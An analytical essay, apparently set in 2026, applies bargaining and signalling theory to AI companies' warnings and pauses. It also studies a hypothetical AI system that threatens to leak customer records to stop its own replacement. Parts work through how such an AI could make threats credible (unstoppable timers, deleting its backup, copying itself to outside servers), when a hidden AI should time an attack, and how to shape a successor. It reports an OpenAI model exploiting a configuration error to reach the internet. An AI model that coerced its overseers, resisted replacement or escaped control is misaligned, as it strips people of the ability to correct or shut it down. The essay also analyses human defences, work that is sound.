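Suppose a company is warning the government about a new model whose danger is a number between 0 and 1. Every value is equally likely, and only the company knows the true one. The government chooses how strict its rules will be and wants the strictness to equal the danger. The company wants rules that are 0.1 stricter than that, perhaps because stricter rules would hurt its rivals. It therefore can't credibly report the exact number. If the government took its reports at face value, the company would report 0.6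 when the danger was 0.5.

A vaguer report can still be honest. Suppose the company says only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the government sets its rules at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the true danger is exactly 0.3, the company wants rules of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the danger is lower, the company prefers 0.15, and if the danger is higher, the company prefers 0.65, so it has no reason to lie.

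The same reasoning gives the cutoff c for any bias b. The government's two choices are c/2 and (1 + c)/2, and the point halfway between them is (1 + 2c)/4. A company at the cutoff wants c + b, which must equal that halfway point, so

c = 1/2 − 2b.

The cutoff is 0.3 when the bias is 0.1 and falls to 0 when the bias is 0.25, at which point the government learns nothing from what the company says. A smaller bias allows more precise reports. If the company wants laxer rules than the danger warrants, the cutoff is above one half.

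| What the company wants | Reports the government can believe | Rules it then chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules 0.05 too strict | Below 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; above 0.47 | 0.07; 0.30; 0.73 |
| Rules 0.1 too strict | Below 0.3; above 0.3 | 0.15; 0.65 |
| Rules 0.1 too lax | Below 0.7; above 0.7 | 0.35; 0.85 |
| Rules wrong by 0.25 or more, either way | None | 0.5 |

So a biased warning can still be useful. In the second row, listening to the company cuts the government's average squared error by 63 per cent compared with hearing nothing. But a warning is much more useful when it comes from a company that strict rules would hurt. If that company says the danger is high, the government can conclude that it is above 0.7. If a company that wants strict rules says the same, the government can conclude only that it is above 0.3.

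Much of the argument over Anthropic is about which row it belongs in. Sacks in effect puts it in the last row. Its defenders would put it in the third, because a company selling AI loses money whenever a rule delays a release. The answer probably depends on the rule. Willison (2026) noted that, before the employees' letter came out in July, Amodei had called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. That rule would protect Anthropic's products, so its warnings about copied models deserve strong skepticism. A warning that comes with a request to keep companies liable for their own carelessness deserves less.

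Agreement between speakers with different interests is also better evidence than a warning from one speaker. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" worked for competing companies, and many of them would presumably lose from a slowdown that hurt their employers, but established companies may share an interest in keeping newcomers out. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories asked only for support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberate pacing, which a person could endorse without believing that anyone should slow down yet.

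Real statements are rarely pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a scale that runs from cheap talk to statements the listener can check, where the speaker can keep quiet but can't lie. An essay on a chief executive's website is close to cheap talk. A prospectus is further along the scale, because investors can sue over a false one.

A regulator could get AI companies to publish their safety results by assuming the worst about anything they left out. The company with the safest model would publish first, and the next safest would follow to avoid being lumped in with the rest, until only the company with the most dangerous model kept quiet. This works only if the regulator knows what results there were to publish. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that Anthropic's own reports fall short here: "we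 are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

His remedy is to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access an employee has. In September, Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. By the end of November, Mowshowitz thought the companies were doing good things but giving evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect their own intellectual property.

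### When a pause is evidence

A company can also back up its warnings with a costly signal, an act that a company with other beliefs or aims would find too expensive to imitate. Suppose that being believed about danger is worth 12 to any AI company, through a better reputation and friendlier rules. A company that fears its next model gains a further 8 from a pause, because it expects to avoid an accident. If the pause costs 10, companies will pause whether or not they have this fear, so an observer learns nothing. If it costs 15, only a company with the fear will pause. If it costs 25, neither will. So a pause is good evidence of alarm only when it costs more than the company gains from being believed.

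In August 2026, after the July attack, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. In September it stopped work on its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but a company has to fix a security flaw like this anyway, if only to avoid lawsuits. That pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI had a security problem than that it would make a sacrifice for public safety.

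A longer delay followed. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it did not reliably stay within set limits in tests. OpenAI gave up sales by holding the model back, which cost more than any of the essays did. But business customers wouldn't want a program that exceeds its instructions either, so even a company with no concern for the public might have done the same.

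OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, published a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

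Anthropic's delay is easier to read as a signal because no incident forced it. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that the company postponed the start of pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, though UA.News adds that smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the delay.

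Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed case against seeing the pause as a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. New versions of its products came out ten days before the share sale, and the share price rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the essay. In the terms of the example above, a pause that raises the share price may have a negative cost.

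Index funds had to buy Anthropic's shares on 30 November, so, as Tech Trenches itself says, nobody can tell how much of that day's rise was due to the essay. The rise is also weak evidence of what the delay was worth, because the October prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and investors could already have allowed for its cost before they bought any shares. The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement there carries legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts this but notes that the dates still come from Anthropic.

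Anthropic's record on promises is mixed. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A promise that its maker can rewrite whenever it becomes hard to keep is close to cheap talk, so the change gives people good reason to discount Anthropic's later promises. A defender could reply that the company withdrew a commitment it no longer meant to keep, and then delayed training in November though no pledge required it to.

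Anthropic's newest commitment has the same weakness. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and for now Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Google's endorsement may have required the least commitment. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, supported Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Google then released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker reports. This broke no promise, because Amodei had defined pacing as taking enough time over safety, not as stopping releases, so a company could agree to his proposal while committing itself to little.

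Even a very expensive pause proves only that a company believes in the danger. Manton recalls that some people now at Anthropic were worried in 2019 about GPT-2, an early language model that looks harmless today. Their worry may have been sincere but mistaken.

### Offers to slow down if others do

None of these statements is an ultimatum. Amodei's worry about what more capable agents could do within six to twelve months is a forecast, and he doesn't say that Anthropic will penalize anyone who hasn't acted by then. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. It also says that every developer should be willing to promise the same, but it names no date or penalty.

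The companies have made conditional offers. In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. According to a summary from Fudan University, this meant that well-resourced laboratories in several countries would pause at once, under the same conditions and with effective verification. Anthropic thought a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind and achieve much less.

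A company loses nothing by making an offer like this unless somebody accepts it. In the two-company example, an honest company would offer to slow down if its rival did, because both would then get 6. A company that planned to cheat would make the same offer, because it would get 8 if its rival slowed down and it didn't. Tech Trenches describes Anthropic's June position as "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival will always refuse. Evaluators matter most here because, if they could catch a company that was secretly racing, a cheat would no longer expect to get 8, and an offer to slow down would be worth more.

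Amodei's offer is also limited, because he wants AI to advance more slowly but calls stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable". He does say Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If he would, his only real objection is that others won't join, and they could remove it by joining. Otherwise, people should know that no action by rivals or governments would lead Anthropic to accept a full stop.

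No developer has gone further and threatened anyone, because a threat from one company would have little credibility. A company could tell Congress that it will stop training unless a law passes by March, but stopping alone would cut its own payoff from 4 to 1, and its rivals would welcome it. The leading companies could make a far more serious threat together, but Amodei says that some kinds of coordination between them are legally difficult and would need government support. Governments did not offer that support in September. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

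### Pressure from the state

The clearest use of coercion between an AI developer and a government in 2026 was by the government. Early in the year, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

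Such a label suits compellence because the government can remove it once the company gives in, whereas the system in the Friday case couldn't take back published records. The label also made Anthropic's refusal a costly signal. A company that kept its limits on military use only as advertising would have had good reason to drop them quietly at that point. The episode is better evidence that Anthropic was sincere about those limits than that it was sincere in its warnings about losing control of AI.

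The refusal gave Anthropic little power over what the military did. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down, and a supplier has hardly any leverage over a buyer who can get much the same thing elsewhere. Nearly a thousand employees of those two companies signed an open letter urging them to resist the Pentagon's pressure too. If the companies had resisted, the Pentagon would have had far fewer alternative suppliers.

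## Whether the weaker side would believe a threat and give in

Before noon on Friday, the engineers have to guess whether the system will publish the records if they go ahead with the replacement, and whether it will leave the records alone if they cancel. An ultimatum can fail if the people receiving it doubt either the threat or the promise not to carry it out if they comply.

Suppose the company would lose 0.3 from publication and 0.1 from cancelling the replacement. If the engineers are sure that the system will publish after a refusal and won't publish after a concession, they should give in. But suppose they think it will publish with probability 0.9 if they refuse and 0.7 if they give in. The expected loss is then 0.27 from refusing and 0.31 from giving in, so they should refuse even though they think the system will very likely publish. In general, giving in is better only if it lowers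 the probability of the harm by more than the loss from meeting the demand divided by the loss from the harm, which is one third here.

### Making the threat believable

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways leaders can make a threat believable. They can tie their hands by setting up a penalty that they will suffer only if they back down. Fearon has in mind audience costs, the punishment that voters and others at home inflict on a leader who threatens and then does nothing. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive beforehand, such as mobilising troops.

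Suppose publishing the records would leave the system 0.2 worse off than quietly giving up. The engineers will then expect it to give up. If it can arrange to lose 0.25 by giving up, it will publish, so they should believe its threat. Spending money beforehand works differently, because the money is gone whatever the system does at noon. As with a developer's pause, the expense only shows how much the system cares.

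In Fearon's model, nobody bluffs with either method. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely. A leader who does so loses nothing by it if the other side gives in, but cannot back down if it refuses.

Mobilising troops costs money whether or not war comes, and it makes victory more likely if war does come. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) shows that bluffing can again be worthwhile once a model includes both effects. An AI that copied itself onto outside servers before making a demand would be in a similar position to a mobilising state. The copies would improve its chances in a fight, but they wouldn't prove that it meant to fight.

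A prime minister who makes a public threat and then backs down may lose office, which makes the threat more believable. Political scientists call such penalties audience costs, and an AI mostly can't rely on them. A system that expected to bargain with people for years might still carry out its threats to protect its reputation, but a system due to be replaced at six on Friday won't bargain again unless it wins.

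An AI has better mechanical ways to commit itself to carrying out a threat. One is the timer that it cannot stop. Another is to delete the stored copy of itself that the company would have kept, so that it can no longer lose that copy by publishing. Deleting the copy would make the threat more believable, but it would also destroy something the engineers could have offered in return for the records.

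The engineers still have to be convinced that the system can't back down. The system can show them the timer's code, but it can't easily show that no other program can stop the timer. Anything it reveals to convince them may also help them disable it.

Sinking costs has a different problem, which is that people may not recognise a sacrifice even when the AI system has made one. Governments know roughly what a rival spends to move an army to a border, but nobody knows what a program gives up, by its own standards, when it wastes a day of computing power. The system could publish ten records as a sample, but this would mainly show that it has the records.

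### The record of states

The best evidence on how often such threats work comes from threats between governments. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it didn't. He left out threats made during wars or against rebels or terrorists. The target did what the challenger demanded in 87 episodes, or 41.4 per cent. Few of the threats carried an explicit deadline, because leaders like to keep their options open, so full ultimatums, with a deadline like the Friday one, are rarer than the theory might suggest.

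| Circumstances | Episodes | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| Challenger had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilised or staged manoeuvres | 162 | 50.0% |
| Challenger made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
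| Challenger was a democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
| Challenger was not a democracy | 145 | 42.1% |

Democratic leaders' threats worked no better than other leaders', even though democratic leaders should find it easiest to commit themselves to a threat, because voters can remove them. Threats with a show of force worked four times as often as threats without one. That fits the idea of costly signals, but the states that mobilise may also be the ones that already cared most about the outcome.

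The figures on military strength are more surprising, but they are simple comparisons of two groups. Strong states may get into harder disputes or ask for more. The data also omit every case in which a weak state gave in before anyone threatened it, which is presumably where overwhelming strength works best. The figures therefore count against the assumption that a much stronger side can get its way just by asking, but they don't show that strength is a handicap.

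The weaker side can refuse an ultimatum and still not get its way. Saddam Hussein rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait, and the United States and its allies then drove his army out. People who refused an AI's ultimatum might likewise lose more than the AI had demanded.

### Why the weak refuse the strong

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains the refusals by what the target expects to happen next. A state that gives in shows that others can push it around, which invites another demand. Suppose the target loses 0.3 if it resists, which ends the matter, and 0.1 each time it meets a demand. A target that expects two demands should meet both, but one that expects more than three should refuse the first, even if it is certain to be defeated. If each concession brings another demand with a fixed probability, the expected number of demands exceeds three when that probability is above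 two thirds.

The target has more reason to refuse if its concessions make the other side stronger. If the first demand is 0.1 and each later one is 50% larger than the last, three demands add up to 0.475, so a target that expects at least three should refuse the first. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to go away. An AI that demanded computing power would put people in this trap, though one that asked only to stay in service might not.

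A challenger that understood this could ask for less, or offer something in return, and even a target worried about its reputation would accept. Sechser argues that strong challengers tend to underestimate how much they need to offer. In the example, a target that expects two further demands of 0.1 will concede at most 0.1 now. A challenger that considers only the current dispute will see that the target would lose 0.3 by resisting, ask for nearly that much, and be refused.

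Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that strong challengers may fail more often even without making any such mistake. As in the earlier example of hidden costs, the challenger doesn't know whether its target is tough or weak. Suppose the challenger would win a war with probability 0.5, and the war would cost a tough target 0.1 and a weak one 0.3. If there were only one dispute, the weak target would give up as much as 0.8. If both sides expect a second dispute worth half as much, it will give up only 0.7, because by refusing it can pass for a tough target and face a smaller demand next time.

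The challenger can demand a share of 0.6, which either kind of target would accept, or gamble on 0.7, which a tough target would refuse. If war would cost the challenger 0.1, it gambles whenever it thinks the chance of a tough target is below 50 per cent. If it grows stronger, so that its own cost of war halves and each kind of target's cost rises by half, it chooses between a different pair of demands and gambles whenever that chance is below 60 per cent. Its threats then fail more often, but it is better off because it wins more when they succeed.

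Sechser uses the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939 to illustrate both arguments. Soviet negotiators spent months trying to find out how much the Finns would concede, at one point asking repeatedly over a map, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns refused to cooperate. After more than three months of war, which killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, they ceded more land than Stalin had first demanded.

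This outcome looks better for Finland when compared with what happened to its neighbours. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave in to Soviet demands that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following year, while Finland kept its independence. We can't tell from one war whether refusal caused the difference, but the comparison shows why a weak country might reasonably fight over a few islands.

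Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro give a simpler explanation for such refusals in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. They think the target often refuses because it expects the challenger to come back for more whatever the target does, so it sees no point in handing over anything now. In those cases, it isn't trying to build a reputation.

If an AI is unsure how determined people are, refusing once may teach it to ask for less. If it already understands people well, it will learn little from their refusal, so Sechser's reason for refusing is weaker. The simpler reason still applies, because it depends only on what people expect the AI to do.

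### Power makes promises weaker

Cebul and his colleagues tested their idea on 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Each read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some respondents learned that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others that the United States was. Some read that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over a different group of islands, and others that it had later pressed Vietnam for more.

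Chinese superiority made people more likely to believe the threat and less likely to believe that China would stop after a concession. The first effect was about twice as large, so on balance people were less willing to resist. A record of restraint towards Vietnam made them about 13 per cent less willing to resist, without making the threat less believable.

This seems to contradict Sechser's historical figures, in which stronger challengers failed more often. Strength may well make people more willing to accept a given demand while also tempting challengers to demand more, and the survey could not capture the second effect because every respondent considered the same demand. The respondents were also members of the public considering a single invented crisis, in which they had nothing to lose.

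The typical respondent thought it about as likely as not that China would carry out its threat, so greater military power could still make the threat much more believable. Cebul and colleagues note that when people already believe a threat, more power may do little except weaken the promise to stop if they give in. Nobody would doubt the threats of an AI that could obviously defeat humanity, but it would have to convince people that it would keep that promise.

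A record of restraint could help, but a new AI model doesn't have one, and the behaviour of earlier models is weak evidence of how it will behave. Even a good record offers limited protection. Before dismantling his nuclear programme in 2003, Libya's ruler, Muammar al-Gadhafi, sought and received assurances from the United States that it wouldn't press for his removal, but it intervened militarily against him in 2011.

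The same difficulty arises when people make the demand, since an AI that accepts an off-switch has to trust whoever controls it next.

### What people do with unfair offers

Everything so far assumes that the weaker side weighs possible losses and probabilities. Laboratory experiments with the ultimatum game suggest that people also refuse offers because they find them unfair. In the earliest, reported in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* by Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), proposers divided pots of 4 or 10 Deutsche marks, and both sides got nothing if the responder refused. According to Falk's summary in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, proposers offered 37 per cent on average and an even split in 7 of 21 games. When the participants returned a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

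Later experiments gave similar results. Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues combined 75 results from 37 papers in 2004 and found that proposers offered about 40 per cent on average and that responders refused about 16 per cent of offers.

Who makes the offer seems to matter. In a 2003 study by Alan Sanfey and colleagues, 19 people responded to proposed splits of $10, some from other people and some from a computer. They refused low offers from people more often than the same offers from the computer. One natural explanation is that people don't feel cheated by a machine that has no use for the money. They might react to an AI more as they do to another person if it wanted something for itself and took it at people's expense.

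Fabian Dvorak and colleagues published an online experiment in 2025 in which 3,552 people played several economic games. In some of them, ChatGPT made decisions for the other player, and people then behaved less fairly, trusted less and cooperated less. The effect disappeared when people were unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. None of the games involved a threat, so the experiment is better evidence that people are cool towards AI bargainers than that they would defy them.

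Students who turn down two marks lose the price of a coffee, and people behave differently when the stakes are large, so these refusals don't show that a sixth of humanity would refuse an AI's ultimatum. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran experiments in poor villages in north-east India, published in 2011, with pots ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees. When the pot was 20,000 rupees, worth many months' wages, responders refused almost no offers.

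There are also reasons to expect more refusals outside the laboratory. The participants were dividing money the experimenter had just given them, whereas an AI would be asking people to give up something they already had, and people tend to resist losses harder than they pursue gains. The participants also didn't have to worry that the proposer would come back with more demands. Finland's leaders refused even though they had far more at stake than any villager.

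The experiments also show an advantage in being a little unreasonable. Proposers can offer almost nothing if they expect people to accept anything, but they have to offer more if they expect some people to refuse out of anger. The higher offers also go to people who would have accepted a low one.

### Racing to commit

A responder known to refuse bad offers has in effect committed to refusing them, and the proposer may have made a commitment too. Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller who bargain by post. Each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. If the two offers are incompatible, there is no sale, although both wanted one.

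Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1. Each can commit itself to taking 0.7 or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they split the prize evenly, and if only one commits, the other settles for 0.3. If both commit, they fight, and each ends up with 0.1. When neither can see what the other has done, there is an equilibrium in which each commits half the time. A quarter of negotiations then end in a fight, and each side gets 0.4 on average instead of the 0.5 it would get if both stayed flexible.

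Neither side in this model has private information about its strength. Baliga and Sjöström find the same in a more general model, in which the risk of war never disappears as long as a side loses little enough by trying to commit. They point to the 1750s, when France and Britain both built forts in the disputed Ohio valley to strengthen their claims. Neither government wanted a war, but local commanders clashed and neither government could then back down.

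Committing may be very easy for software. In a 2019 post, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the "commitment races problem". If the side that commits first can force the other to adapt, each side has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully about the commitment. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help, because the other side may commit while one side is still thinking.

AI systems may be able to make more flexible commitments than a signed letter allows. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026, uses that possibility to model two AIs bargaining with each other. Each AI eventually settles on a bargaining procedure, or program, that can depend on the other AI's program. In one simple example, an AI demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept. Otherwise it insists on at least half and fights if they can't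 agree. An AI with a program like this doesn't have to give in to whoever commits first.

Until both programs are fixed and known, each AI can commit to part of its program, or take time to think and develop better ways of committing. It can also open or close the channel through which it learns what the other has committed to. Closing the channel can help because the other AI has no reason to try to influence it by committing to a high demand that it won't hear about.

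With the numbers above, suppose an AI that keeps listening is certain to hear that its opponent has committed to 0.7, and so has to settle for 0.3. If it closes the channel and holds out for half, it gets 0.5 if the opponent stays flexible and 0.1 if the opponent has committed anyway. Closing the channel is better as long as the chance that the opponent has committed anyway is below one half. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because the opponent might do the same.

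The model makes the strong assumptions that commitments are fully credible and that neither AI has private information. These fit humans worse than AIs. An AI might one day be able to prove how its program works, but people can't let anyone inspect their future decisions. They have to rely on laws, standing orders and habit to make their commitments credible, and other people can change these.

However, people can close the channels through which an AI could threaten them. A company replacing an AI system could make sure that the system can't send messages to anyone with the power to cancel the replacement. The system would then have little to gain from making threats, but it also couldn't warn those people if the new system had a dangerous fault.

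### Giving threats a harmless target

Some commitments could make failed threats less damaging. In 2018, Tobias Baumann described giving an AI a "surrogate goal", an extra goal that doesn't matter to anyone, such as preventing the creation of a platinum sphere of one exact size. Its designers make the AI care about preventing the sphere as much as it cares about preventing the harm its owners fear. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead, and nobody gets hurt if talks fail and the extortionist carries out the threat.

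Suppose the company in the Friday case lets an AI assistant negotiate for it. The assistant gives in to four fifths of threats, losing 0.1 each time, and each of the rest ends in harm worth 0.3. The company loses 0.14 per threat on average. If every threat targeted the surrogate goal instead, the company would lose only the 0.08 from concessions. The threatener would receive as much as before, so it would have no reason to object.

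The arrangement has to change nothing else. If the assistant gave in more readily to threats against the platinum spheres than to threats against customer records, it would attract more threats. If it gave in less readily, threateners would target the records again. Threateners would also have to believe that the assistant really cared about the spheres. Human negotiators can't just decide to care about a sphere they know is worthless. An AI that wanted to publish the records for its own reasons would not switch to threatening the spheres.

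### A policy of never giving in

The simplest commitment humans can make is to refuse every threat and say so in advance. This works on a threatener that wants only the concession. Suppose the system loses 0.02 by obtaining the records and writing its message, and gains 0.1 from a concession. If it would drop the matter after a refusal, threatening is worthwhile only when the engineers give in more than one time in five. If it has committed itself to publishing after a refusal, and would lose another 0.1 by doing so, threatening is worthwhile only when they give in more than three times in five. The engineers therefore don't need to refuse every time, and a threatener that has committed itself is easier to deter, as long as it hasn't sent the threat yet.

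A policy of refusing threats can do great harm when a system will carry out its threat despite the policy. Suppose a company that always pays receives ten threats a year and loses 0.1 each time, or 1 in all. It then adopts a policy of refusal, and nine of the threats stop coming, but the tenth system carries out its threat. The policy has still saved the company money if the harm is a leak that costs it 0.3, but it is a catastrophe if the harm is a pandemic with a loss of 1,000, at least if paying would have prevented it.

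More generally, refusal is the better policy if the share of threats that would still be made despite it, multiplied by the harm they would do, is less than the loss from conceding. That share must be below a third if the harm is three times the loss, and below one in ten thousand if the harm is ten thousand times the loss.

A policy of never yielding to an AI would be least believable when the stakes are highest, which is when people would most want it to work. The United States has a reputation for strictly refusing to negotiate with non-state groups that take its citizens hostage, as Cebul and his colleagues mention. It can keep to this rule partly because each case endangers few people. A government that had promised never to yield to an AI would have strong reason to break its promise if keeping it endangered millions of lives, and the AI would know that.

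The AI could also bypass the government and threaten someone more likely to give in, such as an engineer with the right password. A rule that no single person can grant a concession would help, and it would be easier to keep than a promise to resist threats.

It can also be hard to tell a threat from a warning. If people announce that they listen to warnings but refuse threats, an AI can first set up the harm on a timer and then truthfully warn them about it. A sensible test is whether the AI would have prepared the harm if it had known that nobody would ever give in. If not, people should treat the message as a threat, however it is worded. But applying this test requires knowing the AI's motives, which the engineers can't see.

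The engineers have more control over how much harm the system can do. If the company had encrypted the customer records, so that publishing them would harm it by only 0.05, cancelling the replacement would hurt the company more than the worst the system could do. The engineers could then refuse without having to guess what the system wanted.

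## How forecasts of AI capability change the incentives

Encrypting the records protects the company only against what its AI system can do this week. In a longer negotiation, both sides have to guess how capable the AI will be by the end, and their guesses affect what they demand and how long they are willing to wait.

### How much could change in 18 months

Many forecasts start from an AI model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

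Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the length of tasks AI models can complete had been doubling about every seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that it now doubles about every four months. Over an 18-month negotiation, that length would grow about 6-fold at the slower rate and about 23-fold at the faster one. Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks in early 2026. If talks had begun then, the best models by the end would handle tasks nearly two working weeks long at the slower rate and nearly seven weeks long at the faster one.

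Faster expected progress gives humans more reason to act early. In the two-period model, when the AI makes the later offer, humans with a 0.8 chance of winning do better to fight now if they expect that chance to fall below 0.6. If each doubling lowered their chance by 0.05, an illustrative figure, it would be 0.67 after 18 months on the slower trend and 0.575 on the faster one. Humans facing the same AI would then keep the peace if they believed the slower forecast and fight now if they believed the faster one.

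The 0.05 is the weak point of this example. Goldstein argues that nobody can turn a test score into a chance of winning, and the same applies to task length. A model that becomes twice as good at long programming tasks gains little leverage if engineers can still unplug it. It might gain a great deal if a power company gave it control of a grid, even if its time horizon didn't change. Humans can also use new models to defend themselves, so progress in AI doesn't only help the AI they are bargaining with.

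The time-horizon scale is uneven even as a measure of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every method tried for handling uncertainty in the human times. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is about five months of progress at the faster rate.

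METR's tasks also favour work that a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Negotiating with a government is probably more like designing those tests than like fixing software.

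Results from real work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 35 per cent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours in October, up from 13 per cent in March. METR had already put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such forecasts and real work is widening. *Our latest work* lists a similar result from November by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which tried six leading models on its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees. The OpenAI figures still show rapid improvement, but they are a reason not to assume that a 23-fold increase in task length means an equal increase in anything else.

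### Growing stronger or being replaced

A forecast of fast progress can make humans hurry but make an AI more willing to wait. Suppose the hidden AI from earlier, whose surprise attack is worth 0.4 now and would be worth 0.8 once it was stronger, needs three doublings to get there. Each month there is a 4 per cent chance that its developers discover or replace it, leaving it with nothing. If the doubling time is four months, it has to wait a year, and waiting is worth 0.49. If the doubling time is seven months, it has to wait 21 months, and waiting is worth only 0.34. The AI therefore waits if it expects fast progress and attacks now if it expects slow progress.

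But people can read the same forecasts and tighten their controls. If tighter controls raised the monthly risk to 8 per cent, waiting would be worth 0.29 even with fast progress, and the AI would do better to attack now or offer a deal.

This example assumes that one AI keeps growing stronger, but the published trends are drawn across different models. Anthropic's data points are for Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.6. A model benefits from the trend only if its developer keeps improving it without changing its goals, or if it can get better tools and more computing power for itself.

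A misaligned AI might also leave the attack to a successor with similar goals. Suppose attacking now is worth 0.4 to the AI, and the successor's attack would be worth 0.8 if their goals were identical. Waiting is then better as long as the successor would deliver more than half of what the present AI wants. The present AI might therefore try to influence its successor's goals. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, though writing code is very different from choosing the next model's goals.

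A model that expects a successor with different goals has a reason to hurry. The system in the Friday case has a known replacement time, but other models can only estimate theirs. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led Epoch's index, which combines results from many tests, for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. An 18-month negotiation would last about eleven times as long.

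Rubinstein's bargaining model shows how much an AI could lose from this if its bargaining power depends on being the strongest. Suppose the two sides exchange one offer a week, with a weekly discount factor of 0.95 for humans and 0.99 for the AI before allowing for the risk that it loses its lead. If the AI has an even chance of losing its lead within a year, it gets about 69 per cent of the surplus. If that period is seven weeks, it gets about 34 per cent.

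The example overstates the effect because it treats an overtaken model as having nothing left to bargain with. Companies often keep selling a model after a rival has passed it, and an overtaken model with access to a bank's computers can still do harm. On the other hand, a public index misses changes inside the companies. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

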